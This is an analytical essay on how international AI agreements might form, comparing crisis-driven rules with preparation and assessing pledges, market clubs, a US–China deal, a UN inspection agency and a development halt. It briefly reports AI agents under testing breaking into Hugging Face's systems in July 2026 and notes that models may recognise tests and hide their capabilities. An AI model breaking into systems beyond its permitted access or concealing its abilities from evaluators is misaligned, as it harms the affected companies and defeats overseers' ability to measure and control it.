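Chernobyl is the strongest evidence for the theory. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by late September governments had adopted two binding conventions, one requiring them to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries and one on emergency help. They could act this quickly because the IAEA had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The accident made governments willing to turn that expert work into law. Governments took eight years to agree on the safety of the reactors themselves.

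In response to the financial crisis, Basel III raised the minimum high-quality capital that banks must hold from 2 percent of their risk-weighted assets to 7 percent, including a buffer. Yet neither Basel III nor the Financial Stability Board is based on a treaty. Regulators agreed on common standards, and each country then applied them through its own law. A crisis can therefore produce strong rules without a binding agreement between states, which may be relevant for AI if a treaty remains out of reach.

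Major powers may not need to suffer equally to cooperate, as long as each has enough to lose if the others collapse. During the financial crisis, Canada and Australia had no major bank failures, and China's economy grew by more than 9 percent in 2009, though its exports fell. All three still cooperated through the G20. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore overstate how symmetric the harm was when they attribute the success of the financial response partly to all major economies facing bank failures at the same time.

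WannaCry was malicious software that locked computers and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service an estimated £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks. Wilkinson and colleagues also credit the attack with helping to clarify international norms, but UN experts had agreed on those norms two years earlier. The next group of UN experts failed to reach consensus a month after the attack, so at the international level WannaCry is evidence against the theory that disasters bring agreement.

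COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count, and estimates of total excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. Yet it did not produce the strongest international agreement, so the size of a disaster is not decisive. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the poor result to disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts, national competition for vaccines and a weak WHO. Their assessment is a little too harsh, since the amended health regulations bind most countries. But countries still have no strong way to make each other share vaccines or information in the next pandemic.

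The ozone treaty shows that the choice between foresight and crisis can be misleading, because foresight itself produced the shock. The news of the ozone hole, which came before the binding cuts, was the work of scientists who had been measuring ozone for decades, and most people had not felt any harm.

The treaty's Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons is a clearer counterexample. Diplomats had drafted a text years before governments adopted the amendment in 2016, and no disaster came in between. Wilkinson and colleagues cite it to show the value of having a text ready. In 1995, governments even agreed to ban a weapon, lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used it widely.

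Crises are therefore not necessary for agreement, but these exceptions required smaller sacrifices than limits on frontier AI would. Companies could sell substitutes for hydrofluorocarbons, and armies did not depend on blinding lasers. The crisis theory is more plausible where leading powers would have to give up something they value highly. Even there, the four cases suggest that a disaster rarely leads to much cooperation unless governments have a suitable institution and agree on what went wrong.

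### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Earlier that month, the UN panel had warned that nobody could guarantee that agents would follow instructions. The events of the following months are a small test of both views.

Governments took several initiatives that autumn, including the Finnish-Norwegian call, the US–China incident channel, President Trump's accord with AI companies and the Bridgetown summit, but none was binding. Only the call clearly cites such break-ins as its reason, so the others may have had different causes. Less than five months had passed by early December, but governments had adopted two binding conventions in about the same time after Chernobyl.

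Companies had some binding duties in July, but these came from earlier laws, such as the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. Lawmakers wrote that duty before any such break-in, which is a modest success for foresight.

The weak response fits what Wilkinson and colleagues would predict. The break-in did not hurt all the major powers, and no international body had the job of responding. A defender of the crisis theory could also say that the incident was too small to count. That is reasonable, but they should say in advance how large a crisis has to be. Otherwise, they can explain any failure to act by saying that the disaster wasn't big enough.

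Waiting for a larger crisis is also dangerous. One severe enough to overcome the rivalry between the United States and China might do permanent harm. A smaller one could make the rivalry worse, especially if investigators could not tell whether an AI system had acted on its own or on a government's orders. Each country might then blame the other, as governments did over COVID-19, and speed up its own programme.

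### Preparing before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare now for decisions that may only become possible later, which is itself a form of foresight. Preparing is a smaller commitment for a reluctant government than accepting a binding limit. In the earlier example, suppose that preparation costs 1 and cuts the cost of a late rule from 40 to 20. If p is the probability that the danger is real, preparation saves 20p on average, so it is worth doing if p is above 5 percent. An early rule was worth adopting only if p was at least 25 percent. Governments that disagree about how likely the danger is could therefore still agree to prepare for it.

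One option is to draft treaty texts in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that governments first settle a text's scope, main duties and technical terms, and leave the hardest questions about enforcement until they want to bring it into force. The text should consist of separate parts, so that governments can use the ones that suit the crisis. It should also rely on existing bodies where possible, because nobody can build a new inspectorate in a few weeks. Governments could start with duties to report accidents and help other countries, like those in the conventions that followed Chernobyl, because these require no government to give up its AI programme.

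The UN's Global Dialogue could host informal talks on such texts. Its second meeting is due in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The chairs of that meeting have a mandate to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. Diplomats could use these understandings, which would not be treaty texts, to find out which parts of a draft are likely to cause disagreement.

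Someone still has to decide when to use a drafted text. Governments could agree on triggers, conditions that automatically start an investigation, a consultation or stricter supervision. Bank regulators adopted this approach after the financial crisis. They score the largest banks, and any bank above a set score must hold more capital, without a new political debate each time. For AI, a trigger might be a dangerous capability found in testing or an AI system breaking into another country's infrastructure.

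Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments give some support to clear triggers, since players cooperated much better when they had a known target. But missing the target in the game caused the loss, whereas crossing a line set by diplomats has no automatic consequences, so governments would have to attach some that they were willing to carry out. They would also need trustworthy measurements. Developers now set most of the risk thresholds for their own models, with no standard tests or outside verification, and some models may be able to recognise a test and hide what they can do.

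Setting up emergency contacts is the cheapest way to prepare. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The planned American and Chinese channel for AI incidents would serve a similar purpose. Governments also need contacts inside AI companies, and technical experts need to be in touch with one another so they can identify a problem before politicians start blaming each other. During WannaCry, some British hospital trusts shut down their systems because they had not received central advice early enough. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend rehearsing such emergencies and giving government AI institutes a formal role in responding to them.

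Preparation also has risks. A government could misuse emergency powers over AI, so Wilkinson and colleagues want courts to be able to limit them. A text drafted for one kind of accident may not suit the one that happens. Governments may also treat drafting as a substitute for a decision, since a prepared text can sit unused for years. But rules made in a hurry tend to reflect the interests of whoever negotiates them. After the 2008 financial crisis, poorer countries had little say in financial rules that affected them, and drafting an AI agreement before a crisis would give them more time to take part.

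## Which kinds of agreement could work for AI?

Governments that want a text ready before a crisis have to decide what kind of agreement they want. The five main proposals for AI are national pledges under regular review, a club that controls access to its markets, a deal between the United States and China that others join later, a UN agency with inspectors, and a treaty to halt the most powerful systems. Some scholars expect a patchwork of smaller arrangements instead, and a few think that would be enough.

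### How often treaties work

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies that measured what treaties had achieved. The studies came from 24,096 records found in 11 databases, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The review included only treaties with more than two member countries, and combined the results of the 82 better studies statistically.

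Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect overall, and a few may have done harm. Child labour increased in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that this was perhaps because repressive governments signed it for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

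The team also compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules, and enforcement, such as fines or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was linked to success. Poirier told Nautilus that treaties negotiated in small groups also seemed to do better, especially those with fewer than about five countries. Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification, so persuasion during the talks may matter more than the legal duty that follows.

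One weakness of the method is that a treaty can score higher because its effects were measured more precisely. To compare studies of very different subjects, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A treaty that cut pollution by 10 percent, with a standard error of 10 points because few countries kept records, would get a Z of 1, while a treaty that raised trade by 2 percent, with a standard error of half a point, would get a Z of 4. Trade statistics are plentiful, which may partly explain why trade treaties look better. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that the evidence needs to improve, and that nobody has studied some of the treaties rigorously enough to show whether they worked.

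Selection bias is a more general problem, because countries often join treaties they would have obeyed anyway and refuse those that would change their behaviour. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), part of a dispute among political scientists, accepts that this bias exists but argues that a treaty can attract willing countries and still restrain them. The same bias could affect the finding on enforcement, because governments accept penalties more readily in a treaty they expect to obey. Adding penalties to an AI treaty might therefore make it more effective or only keep the United States and China out.

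### An AI Paris Agreement

In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio proposes an AI agreement modelled on the Paris climate agreement. Governments would make commitments and strengthen them over time. They would also agree on what counts as a frontier model, require companies to report incidents, and have independent experts test any system that could threaten cybersecurity, biological safety or critical infrastructure. Technical bodies would keep the rules up to date, and political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments.

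Pledges appeal to hesitant governments because they require little. A country that doubts the danger can promise less than one that fears it, and an American president could probably join without the Senate, as President Obama joined the Paris Agreement. The Harvard International Review article attributes that agreement's wide membership to countries' freedom to set their own targets. Palacio's mandatory duties and consequences would make an agreement stronger but take away much of that freedom, and the countries that Paris attracted with voluntary targets might not join.

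Without consequences, the agreement would depend on reporting and criticism from other members. Hoffman and colleagues found no link between transparency or oversight and success. According to the Harvard article, governments may also hesitate to criticise each other because doing so draws attention to their own failures.

Thomas Hale argued that climate pledges work when early action makes later action cheaper. AI safety testing meets this condition because one country's institute can reuse a test that another has developed, but restraint does not, because each developer that slows down makes it more rewarding for the others to race. Pledges on AI might therefore spread good testing and incident reporting among willing countries, but the most reckless developer's government could still pledge almost nothing.

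### A club with market access as its lever

A club deals with free riding by making it expensive to stay out. In the climate club that the economist William Nordhaus (2015) describes in *Climate Clubs*, each member uses a tax or tradable permits to ensure that emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs at least an agreed amount. Members also put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. Covering all goods, rather than only those that cause high emissions, makes the tariff simple to apply and hard to avoid.

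Nordhaus tested the idea with a model that divides the world into 15 regions, each of which does whatever makes it richest after counting climate damage. One of his examples assumes a carbon price of $25 and that all the other high-income countries have joined. The United States then gains or loses these amounts, in billions of dollars a year:

| | The United States joins | The United States stays out |
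|---|---|---|
| No tariff on outsiders | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| 4 percent tariff on outsiders | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States is $8.2 billion better off outside the agreement if there is no tariff, because it benefits from other countries' cuts while making few of its own, but a 4 percent tariff makes it $44.1 billion better off inside.

Nordhaus ran the model with four carbon prices and with tariffs from zero to 10 percent. No region joined at a tariff of zero. When he started with the members of the Kyoto Protocol and no penalties, the coalition collapsed every time. The tariff needed to hold a large club together depended on how much the club demanded:

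| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9 percent | Every region joins at a tariff of 2 percent or more |
| $25 | 18 percent | Every region joins at a tariff of 2 percent or more |
| $50 | 36 percent | A tariff of 5 percent or more secures over 90 percent of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72 percent | Some regions stay out even at 10 percent |

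The club fails at high prices because the cost of cutting emissions rises much faster than the price. In the model, quadrupling the carbon price makes the cuts about 16 times as expensive, while the tariff hurts outsiders no more than before. At medium tariffs, a club that demanded $100 achieved a lower average carbon price worldwide than one that demanded $50, because so few regions joined the $100 club.

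These results depend on the assumption that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus supposes that governments would first amend trade law to prohibit retaliation. In his example, $36.7 billion of the American gain comes from tariffs on the remaining outsiders. If retaliation cancelled that $36.7 billion, the United States would be only $7.4 billion better off inside, and any further damage to its exports could make it leave. Nordhaus also warns that a club could endanger the open trading system, and that governments should accept that risk only if the climate benefits are clearly worth it.

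Powerful countries have retaliated before. In 2012 the EU required foreign airlines to buy emission permits for flights to and from Europe. China forbade its airlines to comply, the US Congress passed a law that allowed the government to do the same, and the EU suspended the rule for intercontinental flights within a year. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions did not provoke a similar dispute, but in that case the United States and the EU were on the same side.

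President Macron's proposal to make market access depend on the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security would create a slightly different kind of club. By the time of the Bridgetown summit, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call, according to dpa-AFX. Macron listed its three priorities as independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

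His penalty would fall on individual companies instead of whole countries, so it could work even if the American and Chinese governments refused to join. A developer that makes a quarter of its profits in the club's markets would accept rules that cost it less than that. Testing and incident reporting almost certainly would cost less, but the developer would not stop building its best models to keep access to those markets. As with Nordhaus's carbon price, a club that demands too much may achieve less than one with modest demands.

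American companies also make products that the club's members want. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took them offline to comply, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). The government gave security as its reason, so this was not retaliation, but it showed how quickly Washington could withdraw access if Europe shut out American firms. Macron replied that American AI would lose value if customers feared somebody could switch it off, and promised more money for French developers. Both sides would lose from such a fight, though Europe might lose more in the short term because its companies would have fewer good alternatives.

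The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, responded by discussing a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give chosen countries or companies access to advanced American models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that the partners would use the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. This would also be a club, but the United States would control the benefit and could set the conditions for receiving it. The scheme would also deepen the rivalry that an agreement needs to overcome. Palacio warns that her own proposal would fail if it looked like an alliance against China.

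A club can set different requirements for different members. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, adds a second tier to Nordhaus's model, in which countries only have to charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price. This gives first-tier countries an extra reason to raise their own price, because second-tier prices rise with it. In his model, emission cuts are four and a half times as large as when countries act alone. An AI club could similarly require less of countries without frontier developers. However, Iverson's first tier consists of the United States and the EU, and an AI club led by Europe would lack the United States, the more important of the two.

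Nordhaus did not model a catastrophic threshold, and notes that one could make coalitions less stable. This matters more for an AI club, because one careless developer outside it could cause a disaster.

### Starting with the United States and China

Two governments can reach an agreement without UN consensus and without paying other countries to join. For instance, the United States and China could agree to test models above a certain capability and share the results with each other, then open the agreement to other countries. Such an agreement would directly address the rivalry between them. Hoffman and colleagues' finding on small negotiating groups is mildly encouraging, although their review excluded treaties between only two countries.

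The best precedent is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. After years of wider talks stalled, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the text in Moscow in less than two weeks. The treaty took effect that October, and more than 100 countries signed it. The three governments could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' territory. An AI agreement could likewise start with the few duties that the United States and China can already check.

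The test ban also had limits. France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and kept developing new warheads.

In November 2014 the American and Chinese presidents announced their countries' climate targets together, 13 months before governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Although not binding, the announcement made it harder for other governments to say that the largest emitters were doing nothing. Nordhaus describes it as a possible example of a small coalition that forms because both members gain.

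His model also shows why a small coalition does too little. In its simplest version, a coalition's share of the world economy determines what fraction it makes of the effort that would be best for the world, and the two are equal. The United States and China produce roughly two fifths of the world's output. If the harm from AI fell on countries in proportion to their economies, these two would ignore about three fifths of it when deciding how careful to be, even though they control most of the computing power. Their leaders might still be careful enough if they feared for their own survival, but they might not be if the threat were a cyberattack that mostly hurt poorer countries.

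A country outside the deal can also undermine it. The United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019 because Russia had broken it, but American officials also complained that China was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. If the United States and China held back on AI, a developer in a third country could catch up. The two governments have more control over such a country than the nuclear powers had in 1963, because few other countries can make or buy enough advanced chips without them.

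A bilateral deal can begin only once both leaders already prefer it to racing each other to develop AI, because the design does nothing to make their governments want an agreement. A club puts pressure on a reluctant developer, and pledges require so little that a reluctant government can make them.

### A UN agency with inspectors

In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, including its chief executive Sam Altman, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Guterres soon supported the idea, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Such an agency could write common safety tests, send inspectors to data centres and call governments together when a model passed a capability threshold. It would help with mistrust, because neither the United States nor China would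 have to rely on the other's inspectors. Countries without AI developers would also have a say in it.

The IAEA's inspections rest mainly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Treaty members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. If the agency's 35-member board finds that a country has broken its inspection agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council.

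North Korea's case shows that under this system the agency can discover a violation in good time but has no power to stop it. Inspectors began work there in 1992 and found within months that the government's declaration did not match their samples. The government refused to let them see two more sites, and in 1993 the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council, which only urged it to comply. Ten years later North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

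One important problem with using the IAEA as a model for AI is that an AI agency would have to inspect the countries that are furthest ahead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to accept inspections, although all five have volunteered some sites. Its main purpose is to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The two leaders in AI, the United States and China, are also permanent members of the Security Council, so either could veto any measure against itself.

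The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model because it treats every member alike. International inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their declared stocks, and all declared chemical weapons worldwide had been destroyed by July 2023. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none ever has, even after Russian agents used a nerve agent in England in 2018. Most armies had stopped valuing chemical weapons before they gave them up, which has not yet happened with frontier AI.

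An agency could also leave enforcement to its members. The UN's aviation agency sets safety standards, but it cannot ground an aeroplane. The United States checks whether foreign regulators meet those standards. If a country's regulator fails, its airlines cannot start new services to American airports. In 2023, the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI. An international body would certify countries' rules, and members would restrict trade with countries that were not certified. This would combine a UN agency's standards with a club's penalties, and it would not need the Security Council's approval.

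Political support for a strong agency is uneven. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written largely by Chinese researchers and companies with a co-leader from Cambridge, calls for a system centred on the UN. The American government rejects that approach. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Altman asked for a milder option, an "international forum" that would set testing standards, analyse risks impartially and help governments cooperate.

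### A treaty to halt development

People who want a halt think the race ought to stop and that the other kinds of agreement would only manage it. They base this on the UN panel's finding that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems. They argue that if nobody knows which model will escape control first, developers should stop well before the danger begins.

Several groups have published detailed plans. *A Narrow Path*, published by the campaign group ControlAI in 2024, calls for at least 20 years without superintelligence. A 2025 draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limited training runs and banned some research until development could continue safely. People could keep using existing AI systems. The draft acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

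Countries have halted a profitable activity before. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Norway objected, as the rules allowed, and still hunts whales. Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling in its own waters. Worldwide catches nevertheless fell sharply, and several species have recovered. But whaling was a declining industry with substitutes for most of its products. A few ships that keep whaling also cannot undo what the others achieve, whereas a single developer that continued could defeat the purpose of an AI halt.

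The whaling ban also supports critics' worry that a halt on AI would last much longer than planned. The commission meant to review the suspension by 1990 and consider new catch limits, but the suspension is still in force. Critics fear that an AI halt would drag on because no test may ever satisfy everyone that superintelligence is safe. They add that people would die of diseases that better AI might have helped cure. Supporters reply that a few years' delay is a small sacrifice if the alternative might be extinction. Much of this disagreement is about how likely extinction is, which cannot be resolved by designing a better treaty.

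Other objections hold even if the danger is great. A halt would become harder to enforce the longer it lasted, as chips improved and training needed less computing power. It would also require the leading countries to give up more than any other design, so it would need the strongest penalties and the best verification. A government that thinks catastrophe is likely might accept a halt on these terms, but a sceptical one would probably refuse even if inspections worked perfectly.

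### Leaving it to overlapping institutions

The Carnegie Endowment paper argues that no single design will govern AI, because its problems are too varied and governments too divided. It expects a regime complex and gives three reasons to welcome one:

- different bodies can work on science, standards, access and security at the same time;
- membership can vary, so that the UN handles some subjects and small groups of capable countries handle others;
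- governments can begin with informal rules instead of waiting years for a treaty.

Climate policy has such a structure, which includes the UN convention, the IPCC, the Green Climate Fund, the International Energy Agency and networks of cities. Governments have sometimes used this arrangement to get around a deadlock. When the climate talks were moving slowly, for example, they used the ozone treaty to limit hydrofluorocarbons.

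The same paper describes two drawbacks. Because nobody is in charge, gaps and duplication are likely and governments are harder to hold to account. Countries that dislike one body can also set up another, and the paper cites cyberspace as a warning of how far this can go when major powers disagree.

The prediction has held up well. Governments have added several bodies and calls since 2024 without putting any one body in charge. The paper's claim that the search for a single institution had faded looks less accurate, because in September 2026 more than 20 leaders asked UN members to explore a new one.

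Whether a patchwork is enough depends on the risk. Product standards, research and help for poorer countries can advance in many places at once, and a gap in one of them does limited damage. A gap in the control of frontier models is more serious, because a developer that no institution covers could cause most of the harm. The Carnegie paper expects some informal rules to become binding eventually, and doesn't claim that informal rules will always be enough. A regime complex could also contain any of the five designs, so governments that accept the paper's prediction still have to choose which parts to build.

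### A developer outside the agreement

Suppose a company trains a model that can break into a power grid's control systems without human help. Members of an agreement have set this capability as a threshold for urgent consultation, but the company's home country never joined. Under international law, a treaty does not bind a country that has not consented to it, so neither the company nor its government has to tell anyone. Members may have seen a large data centre in satellite images, but the images don't show what the model inside can do.

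| Design | Who learns of it | Who may act | What happens if the state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge and review | Whoever the company tells | Members can only criticise | Nothing |
| Market club | Members' regulators, if the company wants to sell there | Each member, in its own market | The company loses sales, and its government may retaliate |
| US–China agreement | Probably both governments, through their intelligence services | Either government, by cutting off chips and cloud services | Most countries would struggle to replace the chips |
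| UN agency | The agency, if a member or an employee reports it | The agency can call a meeting, and the Security Council can order sanctions | A permanent member can veto sanctions |
| Halt treaty | Members that track chips and power use | Members, by sanctions and in the last resort by force | Sabotage or an attack, with a risk of war |
| Regime complex | Several bodies, each with part of the picture | Whichever governments choose to | It depends on who cares enough to respond |

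The UN route is the only one in the table with legal authority over countries that never joined the AI agreement, because Security Council orders bind every UN member. It is also slow, because at least nine of the Council's 15 members would have to vote for the order, with no permanent member voting against it, and they would probably have to judge the danger without having tested the model.

The 2025 draft treaty goes furthest, as it would allow members to sabotage or attack the facilities of a country that was about to build superintelligence, after trying milder measures if there was time. Carrying out that threat against a nuclear-armed country could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent, but the threat would not deter anyone if members were known to be unwilling to carry it out.

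The best design depends on which country refuses to cooperate. If it is a small country that imports its chips, the United States and China together could probably stop the company's next training run within months, but they could not stop it from using the model it already has. If it is the United States, there is no US–China agreement, the American veto blocks action by the Security Council, and a halt treaty has lost one of its two central members. Only the club could still impose a penalty, by refusing to let the company sell the model in its members' countries. The company might then agree to let the members test it.

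Even that works only if the company wants to sell the model, and a model can do harm before it goes on sale. OpenAI was still testing the agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.
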